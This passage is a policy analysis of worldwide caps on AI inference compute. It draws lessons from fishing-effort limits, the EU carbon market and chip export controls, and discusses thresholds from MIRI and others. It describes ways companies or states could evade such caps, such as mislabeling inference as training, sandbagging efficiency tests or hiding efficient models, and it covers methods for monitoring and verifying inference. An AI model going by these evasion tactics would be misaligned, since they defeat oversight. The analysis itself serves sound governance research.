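Many governments restrict the number of fishing boats, their size or their days at sea instead of the catch. Owners then have a reason to catch more with each permitted boat or day, for instance by using better nets or sonar. Fisheries scientists call the gradual rise in catching power "technological creep".

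According to the FAO, the United Nations food agency, regulators of Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery once restricted the number of trawlers, their size and the power of their main engines. During the 1990s, owners towed longer nets instead. In 2000 regulators began to limit net length, and in 2005 they cut the permitted length by 25%. Parker, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Revision of the Northern Prawn Trawl Fishery fishing power data series*, found that since 2008 the fleet has moved to more powerful engines, thinner netting that creates less drag, and rigs that tow four nets instead of two.

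Regulators had banned four-net rigs in 1987. A 2005 engineering study, which Parker and colleagues summarize, estimated that a boat could catch 10% to 26% more with four nets than with two of the same total length. The gain might be close to zero for boats that already towed small nets very fast, as the cuts in net length had encouraged them to do. Towing faster also used more fuel over the same distance. Similarly, an AI company under a capacity cap might waste operations to get more from each chip.

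Parker and colleagues estimate that a boat's fishing power has increased sixfold since 1970, or about 3.6% a year. The fleet has shrunk from more than 300 boats to about 52, but with six times the power, 52 boats can catch as much in a day as 312 of the old ones. The estimate may be too high because it assumes that the benefits of some older technologies never fade, and it fixes the size of those benefits in advance. In earlier tests, fixing them in advance always gave a higher result than estimating them from the data.

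Most other estimates are lower. Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed more than 50 studies in 2019 and found an average increase of 2% a year, which the University of British Columbia describes as a doubling every 35 years. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* puts the average at 3.5%, with 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones. These rates don't show that limits caused the improvement, since fishers have good reasons to buy better equipment even without limits.

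Catching power may even stop rising under a limit. A group of Pacific island countries sells tuna boats a limited number of fishing days, which should encourage owners to catch more each day. Yet Hamer and Teears (2026), in *Examining Indicators of Effort Creep in the WCPO Purse Seine Fishery*, found no clear increase since 2008 in the catch per day or in how often boats set their nets. The big improvement came between 1990 and about 2007, when boats adopted drifting rafts that attract fish and carry satellite buoys, and the catch per set around floating objects rose. That catch then leveled off, perhaps because newer sensors worked less well than expected, or because access fees and national boundaries kept boats from following the rafts. Scarcer fish could have hidden the effect of better technology, but the latest assessment suggests that the stock of skipjack, the main species, has been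 fairly stable since about 2010.

However, the tuna boats' logbooks became less reliable because crews increasingly recorded time spent searching for fish as travel, which doesn't count as fishing. Hamer and Teears therefore used satellite tracking to estimate fishing days. An AI company under an operations cap would have a similar reason to record inference as training.

Regulators can offset technological creep by lowering the limit. Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, use this rule in a simulation of the world's fisheries:

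permitted fishing effort = target fishing mortality / catchability

Fishing mortality is the rate at which fishing removes fish from a stock, and catchability is the fishing mortality that one unit of effort produces. If catchability grows 5% a year, as in Scherrer and Galbraith's main scenarios, permitted effort has to halve about every 14 years to keep fishing mortality the same. They call this a "Red Queen race", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in place.

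Since 1996 the Faroe Islands have limited the days that boats may fish in home waters. Boat owners accepted in principle that the number of days should fall by roughly 2% to 4% a year as boats improved, but the government had trouble keeping the limit in line with the improvement. It had no reliable way to track how much boats had improved, and equal cuts seemed unfair to owners of traditional coastal boats, which had improved less. Danielsen (2020), in *Fishing for Sustainability*, concludes that the system failed to control fishing and left stocks overexploited. Subsidies also contributed to the problem by keeping too many boats in business. A reform in 2018 applied its main conservation measures to only part of the home fleet, and Danielsen doubted that it would work.

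### Europe's surplus of carbon allowances

The fishing limits became too loose because each boat could catch more, whereas the EU's limit on carbon emissions did so mainly because demand for allowances fell and supply grew. Under the EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, power stations and factories must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They can trade allowances, but the EU decides years in advance how many there will be.

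In 2009 the recession reduced industrial production, and emissions from the sites in the system fell by more than 11%, but the schedule of allowances stayed the same. Between 2008 and 2012, companies also handed in about 1 billion credits from projects that cut emissions abroad, which let them keep more of their own allowances. Subsidies for wind and solar power further reduced demand for allowances. By 2013 the surplus had reached about 2.1 billion allowances, more than a year's emissions, and the price had fallen from nearly €30 in 2008 to less than €5.

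The foreign credits alone equaled about half of the surplus. The effects of the recession and of renewable energy policies are harder to separate, because both reduced how much coal and gas power stations burned. In the model used for AI, the recession shifted demand down and the credits raised the cap. The surplus is therefore good evidence that a fixed schedule can go badly wrong, but weak evidence that a cap stops binding because companies become more efficient.

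The price stayed above zero because companies could save allowances for later, when they expected supply to be tighter. During the trial period from 2005 to 2007, companies could not carry allowances into the next period, and the price fell almost to zero when it became clear that there were too many. Unused computing time is more like the trial allowances, since nobody can save it for next year.

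The EU first postponed the sale of 900 million allowances. In 2015 it agreed to create the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. If more than 833 million allowances were in circulation, the reserve withheld 24% of the number in circulation from auctions over the following year. If there were fewer than 400 million, it released 100 million. The price rose above €80 by early 2022, although tougher climate targets and expensive natural gas contributed to the increase. In 2023 the EU also canceled about 2.5 billion allowances in the reserve.

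A surplus of permits weakens induced innovation by lowering the permit price. When carbon permits cost €5 a tonne, a company saves only a sixth as much by cutting emissions as it does at €30. If an AI cap exceeded demand, permits would cost nothing, and companies would lose the extra incentive to use less compute, but they would still pay for chips and electricity.

### How AI differs

The main difference is that AI efficiency grows much faster than fishing power. At 2% a year, fishing power doubles in 35 years. If output per FLOP triples each year, it doubles in less than eight months and matches the prawn fleet's sixfold gain since 1970 in about 20 months. The EU's reserve started operating ten years after the recession created much of the surplus, but with output per FLOP tripling each year, an AI cap left unchanged for only two years would allow nine times as much output by the end.

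Improvements can also spread faster in AI than in the prawn fishery, where most boats adopt a new technology within about three years of the first boat. AI companies can install new software on thousands of chips at once, although better chips and memory still take time to build.

Overfishing makes the remaining fish harder to find, so the catch per day eventually falls even with better equipment. AI has no equivalent effect, because completing one task doesn't make the next one harder.

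### Chinese developers under chip controls

US export controls on chips for China are the closest test of what AI developers do when compute is scarce. The controls began in October 2022 and initially restricted chips based on their computing speed and how fast they connect to other chips. Nvidia adapted by designing the H800, which stayed within the limits. The US government restricted that chip too in October 2023, and Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the H20.

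The H20 has much less computing speed than an H100 but more memory. Somala's *Ban the H20*, which argues for tighter controls, reports that the H20 can generate up to 20% more tokens per second than an H100 on some work. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, the H20 has only about a sixth of the processing power of the H200, which uses the same processor as the H100. For each unit of computing speed, the H20 could therefore produce about seven times as many tokens as the H100 on work that suits it. Like the prawn fishers, Nvidia made up for a restricted input (computing speed) with an unrestricted one (memory).

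The best-known Chinese response came from DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 combines a sparse design, lower-precision numbers and latent attention, which shrinks the key-value cache by more than 90%. Somala puts its inference cost at about 1/27 that of OpenAI's o1, a model of similar ability. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that DeepSeek charged roughly 4% as much as OpenAI. The two ratios are almost the same, so Somala's figure may compare prices rather than operating costs. In that case, part of the gap would be OpenAI's profit margin.

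Somala calculates that if China had one-fifteenth as much hardware as the United States but used it 30 times more efficiently, it could run twice as much inference. This holds only if American companies do not adopt the same techniques. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and many details of its methods. Rhodium Group expected developers elsewhere to use them to build larger models, without reducing their spending on compute.

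Some evidence suggests that chip scarcity influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on. They tuned Huawei's Ascend 910C chip until it reached 60% of the H100's inference performance. A company with plenty of Nvidia chips would have had little reason to do this work. DeepSeek has also said that limited access to chips is a serious obstacle.

It is much less clear that scarcity made Chinese developers improve faster overall. Chinese companies had stockpiled H800s before the rules tightened, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia made more than 1 million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. DeepSeek developed its models during this period, when chips were harder to get but far from unavailable. Latent attention also doesn't closely match the shortage created by the early controls, which restricted computing speed and connections between chips. It saves memory but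 uses extra operations. It would still be valuable in a general chip shortage, since each chip could serve more users.

Companies with unrestricted access to chips also improved quickly. The data behind the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given test score include many American models, and Somala describes DeepSeek's savings as a continuation of the existing decline. The controls probably changed the direction of Chinese research more than its speed, but we can't be sure from this case because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips.

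### Fewer chips and less money for research

A shortage of compute could also slow progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. IFP estimated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. IFP argues that a large advantage lets American companies try more model designs and training methods.

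An inference cap would not directly limit such experiments, and companies might even move chips they could no longer use for customers into research. But AI agents now do some of the research, and running them is inference. Somala expects automated research to need inference compute for the agents as well as training compute for their experiments, and thinks early successes could make later ones easier. A cap that counted research agents would slow this process, but exempting them would give companies another reason to mislabel ordinary work as research.

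Even a strict limit on experiments would not stop all progress, since about half of the past innovations in the study described earlier needed no more than eight H100s. But the other half may have been more important, and future innovations may need more compute.

The effect on research budgets depends partly on who receives the money from permits. In the example of the American freeze, users would spend the same amount in 2025 as without a cap if the elasticity were 1, but only 32% of it would pay for computing. The other 68% would be the scarcity price. AI companies that received free permits could keep that money and spend some of it on research. If the government auctioned the permits, the companies would have about a third as much left for chips, research and profit. Investors might also put less money into AI if they expected the cap to limit future sales.

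The table shows how the results of the three-year example would change with the pace of efficiency gains, with its other assumptions unchanged. The last column gives the elasticity above which a cap becomes more restrictive over time.

| Yearly growth in output per FLOP | Tasks a binding cap allows after three years | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 times as many | 0.63 |
| 3-fold | 27 times as many | 0.73 |
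| 4-fold | 64 times as many | 0.78 |

The pace of research strongly affects how much output the cap permits but only slightly affects the break-even elasticity. A cap that slowed efficiency gains would restrain AI output more, but it would also be slightly more likely to bind harder each year.

A cap might speed up efficiency gains at first and slow them later. Companies could quickly get more from their existing chips and models, for example by repeating fewer calculations, and a high price for scarce compute would make that work more profitable. Later gains might depend on new model designs, which take more experiments and money to find. This sequence is a guess, because neither DeepSeek's experience nor the record of fishing and carbon limits shows how AI research would respond to a worldwide cap.

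## Where should a cap be set, and should it change over time?

The right level for an inference cap depends on the cap's purpose. A government that wants to limit how much work AI does has to lower the cap as output per FLOP rises, while one that wants to avoid shortages for ordinary users will usually have to raise it as demand grows.

Suppose output per FLOP triples every year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. It would then be 3^4, or 81, times as high, so to hold total output at its 2026 level, the government would have to cut the cap to about 1.2% of its 2026 level. Suppose also that the amount of inference compute users want doubles every year, reaching 16 times its 2026 level by the end of 2030. To keep permits as scarce as they were in 2026, the government would have to raise the cap 16-fold. That cap would be about 1,300 times as large as the one that holds output constant.

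The world's AI computing power will grow about 6-fold by 2030 if spending stays flat and 39-fold if recent trends continue, according to the earlier estimates. A 16-fold increase is within that range, but demand could grow faster or slower than supply, or even shrink. With a price elasticity of 0.5 and no demand shift, the amount of compute demanded would fall to about a quarter of its 2026 level, and the cap could fall with it.

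Holding output constant would create a very strong incentive to cheat. If the elasticity is 1, the price of an operation rises in proportion to the shortage, so in 2030 an operation would sell for about 1,300 times what it cost to compute. Users would pay only a little over three times as much for a task as in 2026, because at the growth rates in the three-year example, the computing behind it would cost about 400 times less. The difference between the price and the cost of computing would go to companies with permits, or to anyone who ran chips without permits.

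### Three starting levels

Before setting a cap, a government needs to estimate current use. If inference takes half of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents that will exist at the end of 2026, those chips have a combined peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. But nobody has measured inference's share well. If it is 20%, a cap at this level would be 2.5 times current use and would not restrict anyone at first. If it is 80%, users would immediately lose more than a third of the compute they have now.

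The table compares three caps that stay fixed until the end of 2030, assuming demand for compute grows 16-fold. The last three columns show the output each cap would allow, relative to 2026, if output per FLOP grew 2-fold, 3-fold or 5-fold a year.

| Level of the cap | Peak FLOP/s | Share of wanted compute allowed in 2030 | Output at 2-fold | Output at 3-fold | Output at 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
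| Current use | 2.5 × 10^22 | 6% | 16 times | 81 times | 625 times |
| 4 times current use | 10^23 | 25% | 64 times | 324 times | 2,500 times |
| Projected 2030 use | 4 × 10^23 | 100% | 256 times | 1,296 times | 10,000 times |

A cap at current use would leave most demand unmet but let output grow greatly. At an elasticity of 1, an operation in 2030 would sell for 16 times its cost. A task would still cost about 25 times less than in 2026, because each operation would be cheaper to run and the same number of operations would complete 81 times as many tasks. Ordinary users would pay far less per task than they do today, but 16 times what they would pay without a cap. If output per FLOP only doubled each year, the price of a task would fall about 5-fold by 2030. If it grew 5-fold each year, the price would fall nearly 200-fold, and AI systems could do 625 times as much work.

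A cap at projected 2030 use would have no effect for four years if the projection were right. If users wanted only 6 times as much compute in 2030 as in 2026, more than 60% of the permitted compute would go unused. If they wanted 39 times as much, as recent trends in chip supply suggest, the cap would cover about 41% of demand.

The middle cap would start to bind at the end of 2028. This would give companies two years to plan their data centers around it, but by then AI output would already be 36 times its 2026 level. In 2030 the cap would cover from 10% of demand for compute, if demand had grown 39-fold, to 67%, if it had grown 6-fold.

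The pace of efficiency gains also affects how much compute users want, unless the elasticity is exactly 1. If output per FLOP grew 5-fold a year instead of 3-fold and the elasticity were 0.5, users would want about 6 times as much compute as in 2026 instead of 16 times, and the highest cap would not bind. At an elasticity of 1.5, they would want about 44 times as much. If output per FLOP only doubled each year, they would want about 36 times as much at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 7 times as much at 1.5. A government that underestimates efficiency gains may therefore set a cap that is too loose for its purpose, too tight for users, or both.

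### Fixed caps and scheduled changes

In comments on a draft report about AI policy in California, LawAI argued that policymakers have to set some threshold, and that any threshold will eventually become obsolete.

A fixed number is still the easiest rule to write into a treaty. Every renegotiation gives each country a chance to demand a larger share or leave, so governments that expect to agree only once might prefer a cap that never changes. A fixed cap works best when the main aim is to stop the growth of data centers. It soon fails to limit AI's total work, as the table shows.

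Governments could instead agree in advance to lower the cap every year. The next table shows output in 2030, relative to 2026, for a cap that starts at current use.

| Rule | Output per FLOP doubles each year | Triples each year | Grows 5-fold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap stays fixed | 16 times | 81 times | 625 times |
| Cap halves every year | 1 time | 5 times | 39 times |
| Cap falls to a third every year | 0.2 times | 1 time | 8 times |

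Companies could plan for a schedule like this, and the cuts would happen without a new vote. If each major power has a veto, one country could block any cut that required a vote, but it would need the others' consent to stop a scheduled cut.

Setting a schedule means guessing the rate of efficiency gains years ahead, and the guess may be wrong. If governments cut the cap to a third every year and output per FLOP only doubles, AI output falls by 80% in four years. Halving the cap each year is less risky for users, but it allows AI output to grow somewhat if output per FLOP triples. Scheduled increases, meant to protect users, depend on a forecast of demand and could go wrong as Europe's schedule of carbon allowances did.

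Europe's carbon market recovered after governments tightened it. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) notes that emissions covered by the system have fallen by about 47%, and argues that imperfect pricing works better than none. AI leaves less time for such corrections, because output per FLOP would rise about 59,000-fold in a decade if it tripled every year.

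A schedule also has to state whether companies may save unused allowances. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for inference and would let companies save, or "bank", leftover ones for later years. A carbon allowance saved for four years still covers one tonne of carbon dioxide, but an allowance for a fixed number of operations would cover 81 times as many tasks in 2030 as in 2026. Banking could therefore produce a large surge in output just when a declining cap was supposed to be strictest. Letting allowances expire each year would prevent this, but companies would then have no saved allowances to use when demand suddenly rises.

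### Indexing to measured efficiency

An index would adjust the cap automatically, using a rule such as

next cap = current cap × target growth in output ÷ measured growth in output per FLOP

If governments let output grow by 50% a year, the cap halves in a year when output per FLOP triples and falls by a quarter in a year when it doubles. With accurate measurements, permitted output would stay on target however fast engineers improved their models.

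Gains in AI efficiency are hard to measure accurately. Most research estimates how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used data from 2023 to 2025 and found rates of 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on how the results are averaged. Its author expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

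An index based on numbers like these would be close to useless. If the target were 50% growth in output, a measured gain of 2-fold would lower the cap by a quarter, and one of 50-fold would lower it by 97%.

Epoch AI says the estimates are uncertain because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, models reach the top of a benchmark too quickly for anyone to track progress on it over many years, and developers may train models to do well on tests without improving them as much for real work. Different statistical assumptions can also change the estimates a great deal. One critic argued that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

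Inference efficiency should be easier to measure than training efficiency. Regulators can't repeat every large training run, but they can give a fixed set of tasks to this year's best models and last year's, and count the operations each model uses to complete them. Keeping the tasks secret would make it harder for companies to train for them. Regulators would still have to replace the tasks as they became too easy for new models, and the result would depend on whether regulators chose short translations or week-long programming jobs.

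Companies would have a reason to make their models look inefficient, because a lower measured gain in efficiency would mean a higher cap. They could delay an efficient model until after the test or submit one that reasoned for longer than necessary. A government that hoped to slow a rival's AI industry would want the measured gain to be higher. If the rule instead raised the cap to keep up with demand, companies would benefit from exaggerating how much compute their customers wanted.

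An independent agency with access to unreleased models could catch some of this, but it would struggle to check a government that ran its own systems. Ansari rated 20 methods for monitoring inference, verifying operators' reports about it and enforcing rules on it. Companies already use the basic technology for 15 of them, but Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that operates the models itself.

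Even an honest index can make things worse if it is too noisy. Newell and Pizer, in *Indexed Regulation*, compared fixed and indexed limits on pollution. Their test uses the coefficient of variation, which measures how much something varies relative to its average. An indexed limit does better than a fixed one when

(variation of the index ÷ variation of the ideal limit) ÷ correlation between them < about 2

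Indexing a cap works better than fixing it if the index's coefficient of variation, divided by the ideal cap's and then by the correlation between the two, is below 2. Suppose the ideal AI cap has a coefficient of variation of 50%. An index with a coefficient of variation of 40% and a correlation of 0.8 with the ideal cap gives (0.4 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 0.8 = 1, so indexing helps. If the index has a coefficient of variation of 100% and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 4, and a fixed cap would be better. Newell and Pizer applied this test to countries' carbon emissions, using economic output as the index, and found that neither kind of limit was better everywhere.

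Regulators could also adjust for efficiency one model at a time. Christoph proposes tradable permits for high-risk training runs, with a multiplier that makes developers use more permits if their safeguards are weak. An inference cap could apply a similar multiplier to efficiency, so that a model that completed three times as many tasks per operation would use three times as many permits per operation. This would keep output constant without changing the number of permits. But a company would gain no extra output under the cap from developing a more efficient model, and would have an even stronger reason to hide one.

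### Reviews and emergency changes

Many proposals leave adjustments to experts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that a panel meet regularly to revise limits on training compute, based on tests of what models can do at a given level of compute. *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower its limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers could guarantee safety to a very high standard.

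A review can cover things that no formula includes, such as a new kind of cyberattack or a sudden shortage of compute in hospitals. It also gives companies and governments another chance to lobby. The Faroe Islands' government had similar trouble lowering its limit on fishing days as boats improved.

Reviews of an inference cap would have to be frequent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that better inference methods can reduce costs immediately, whereas better training methods take effect only with the next training run. If output per FLOP triples each year, it rises by about 32% between quarterly reviews and about 10% between monthly ones.

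Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, the head of its technical body could change the training limits immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either of the council's initial members, the United States and China, could block approval. For an inference cap, this procedure would work well in a sudden danger but poorly for steady efficiency gains, because the old cap would return whenever the two countries disagreed. Combining reviews with scheduled cuts would partly solve this problem, since the scheduled cuts would continue during a deadlock.

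### A price ceiling

Governments could also promise to sell more permits whenever their price reached a certain level, which wouldn't require anyone to measure efficiency. This would protect users if demand grew faster than expected, and it would limit the profit from running illegal chips.

A price ceiling can turn a strict cap into a loose one. Suppose the cap equals current use, demand for compute grows 16-fold by 2030, and the government sells extra permits whenever the price of an operation, including the permit, reaches three times its cost. At an elasticity of 1, the government would have to sell enough permits to allow about 5.3 times current use. At an elasticity of 0.5, the total would be about 9 times current use, because a high price reduces use less.

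A ceiling fixed in dollars would protect users less each year as hardware becomes cheaper. If the cost of an operation fell almost 5-fold by 2030, a ceiling of three times the 2026 cost would be about 15 times the 2030 cost. At an elasticity of 1, the price without a ceiling would be 16 times cost, so the government would have to sell only about 8% more permits to hold the price at the ceiling. A ceiling set as a multiple of cost, on the other hand, requires somebody to measure that cost. Operators who wanted to resell permits at a high price would gain by overstating it, while those who wanted the government to issue more permits would gain by understating it.

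If a government is mainly concerned with users, a price ceiling seems better than trying to forecast demand. If it is mainly concerned with AI's total output, scheduled cuts to the cap with frequent reviews seem better, perhaps with a very high price ceiling to prevent a complete breakdown in supply. No rule can achieve both aims if demand for AI tasks keeps growing.

### Choosing a unit

The unit determines which improvements can loosen a cap. The table compares five options.

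| Unit | How inspectors could check it | What would raise output under a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP executed | Meters on chips or trusted logs | Better models and less repeated work |
| H100-equivalents | Counting chips by type | The same gains, plus busier chips, more memory and faster connections |
| Inference index | Counting chips and checking how they are connected | Better models and software |
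| Memory bandwidth | Counting chips by type | Larger batches and smaller caches, as well as better models |
| Electricity | Power meters | Better models, software, chips and cooling |

A cap on executed FLOP would probably loosen most slowly, because it removes most of the gains from better hardware. It requires rules for counting operations on lower-precision numbers, such as 8-bit ones. Scher and colleagues would count either the total number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever was higher. Under their rule, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would not lower a company's count, because each 8-bit operation would still count in full.

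H100-equivalents are easier to check. Christoph notes that cloud providers already bill customers for the hours they use each chip. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute and its split between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify now or could soon. But newer chips can do far more inference per H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues define the unit as US export controls do, so replacing H100s with GB300s would raise agentic output 6.7-fold, as calculated earlier.

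An inference index would allow only four GB300s in place of 100 H100s, so agentic output would stay the same. That makes it the best match for a cap meant to limit what chips can do. However, a chip's score depends on the tasks and models used to calculate it. If new software doubled the score of a widely used chip, operators could exceed the cap without adding any chips. Chip companies would also lobby for low scores, because customers could then install more of their chips.

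Limiting memory bandwidth would close the loophole that Nvidia used when it gave the H20 a slow processor and plenty of memory. Operators could respond by serving more users at once, so that they got more tokens each time they read the model's parameters. In the Kimi K2.6 example, raising the batch from 100 users to 870 would give about six times as many tokens for the same data moved. Latent attention would also reduce the data moved per token.

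Electricity is the easiest of the five to measure, but an electricity cap would loosen faster than a cap on executed FLOP. If computing power per watt improves 1.44-fold a year and output per FLOP triples each year, a kilowatt-hour produces 4.3 times as much output as it did the year before, and about 350 times as much after four years. Inspectors would also have to separate AI from other computing. Christoph cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and could use more than 945 by 2030, but these totals include ordinary websites and storage.

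Bornstein and Bedi mix the two kinds of unit. They want to reduce emissions and help smaller AI companies, so they propose a cap on the power used for inference. Each company would receive free allowances according to the formula

allowances = FLOP the company uses × benchmark watts per FLOP × assistance factor

The assistance factor lets regulators give some companies more or fewer allowances. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute, and the benchmark and assistance factor are both 1, so it receives 1,000 watts of allowances. If it needs only 0.8 watts per unit, it can run 1,250 units or sell the surplus allowances.

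This rewards efficient chips, but it doesn't firmly limit operations, because a company that runs more operations this year can claim more allowances later. Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less compute than they do now, but their proof assumes that allowances have a positive price. If companies received more allowances than they needed, the price would fall to zero and the reduction would disappear.

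Executed FLOP seems the best unit for a cap on AI's total output once regulators have reliable meters. Until then, they could count chips and use an inference index to decide how many newer chips may replace older ones. A cap on electricity makes more sense when the aim is to reduce emissions or pressure on power grids.

### How MIRI chose its training thresholds

MIRI has explained its reasons for particular numbers more fully than most other groups have. Its draft agreement caps new training runs at 10^24 FLOP, or 10^22 FLOP without approval, and caps additional training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP.

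MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* starts from the fact that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Researchers can predict some measures of a model's performance from its training compute, but these predictions assume that algorithms and data stay the same. The post compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right choice is to brake. MIRI therefore set the limit below the compute used for the leading models of 2025, even though it did not consider those models dangerous enough to justify a ban.

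The limit also leaves a margin for progress before an agreement takes effect, but that margin could disappear before then. MIRI imagined that an agreement would take one or two years to come into effect. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a developer could match R1 within the limit after about 15 months. If it falls 16-fold a year, the low end of MIRI's later estimate, a developer could do so after six months.

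Practical concerns also affected the numbers. A run of 10^22 FLOP would take about a week on 16 H100s, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident. A run of 10^24 would take two years on the same chips, and inspectors might notice it. A higher limit would be easier to monitor because large data centers are hard to hide, but MIRI gave this less weight than safety.

Lowering the limit every year would not solve the problem for long. Scher and colleagues calculate that if efficiency tripled each year, the cluster size that requires inspection would have to shrink by two-thirds a year. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

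They would therefore restrict research into better training methods and AI chips. Progress can also come in sudden jumps that leave no time to adjust a limit. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. A completely different approach to AI might need much less compute than any current method.

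### Objections to the thresholds

Critics doubt that any fixed threshold can track risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A developer can stay below a threshold by using longer reasoning or distillation. MIRI accepts that compute is only a rough measure of capability, but defends the thresholds because governments can apply them before a dangerous model exists, whereas capability tests come afterward.

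Readers raised two other objections in comments on MIRI's post. One noted that the limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for a "frontier model", so policymakers may dismiss it as extreme. This reader also suspected that the existing thresholds reflect political feasibility rather than safety. Another argued that governments should start from what they can enforce. If somebody could train a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100, inspectors could not reliably prevent it, and governments would need a plan that didn't depend on preventing it.

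The research restrictions may be even harder to enforce. Barnett of MIRI warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not let foreign inspectors into classified programs. If AI systems can do the research themselves, rules aimed at human researchers will achieve much less. Barnett still thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would require some research restrictions, because better algorithms are almost impossible to take back.

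### What applies to inference

MIRI's allowance for progress before an agreement takes effect also applies to an inference cap. If negotiations take two years and output per FLOP triples annually, the cap will allow nine times as much output when it takes effect as when it was chosen. At that rate, 16 exempt H100s could do as much work in 2030 as about 1,300 could in 2026, so exemptions for small clusters would have to shrink as well.

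The restrictions on research would only partly carry over. As drafted, they cover better training methods and more efficient chips, but they don't clearly cover software that serves existing models more efficiently. Engineers could keep improving caching and batching, which would both raise output under a capacity cap, and caching would also raise it under an operations cap. A government that wanted to hold inference output constant would have to restrict this work or keep lowering the cap.

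Scher and colleagues also chose H100-equivalents because they consider speed more important than memory in training. That reasoning is much weaker for inference, where chips often spend most of their time waiting for data.

Whether a cap should be extremely cautious depends on the harm governments fear. Training one catastrophically dangerous model could be irreversible, because nobody could prove that its owner had deleted every copy. Allowing 10% too much ordinary inference for a few months is a smaller mistake, and governments can correct it by lowering the cap. A very low inference cap would also hurt users more than MIRI's training limit, which lets people keep using existing models. These are reasons to start an inference cap near current use and tighten it on an announced schedule.

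Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, neither a worldwide cap of 25 million H100-equivalents nor one 81 times lower would prevent people from running it. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Governments would therefore have to control which models people run, even on small clusters.
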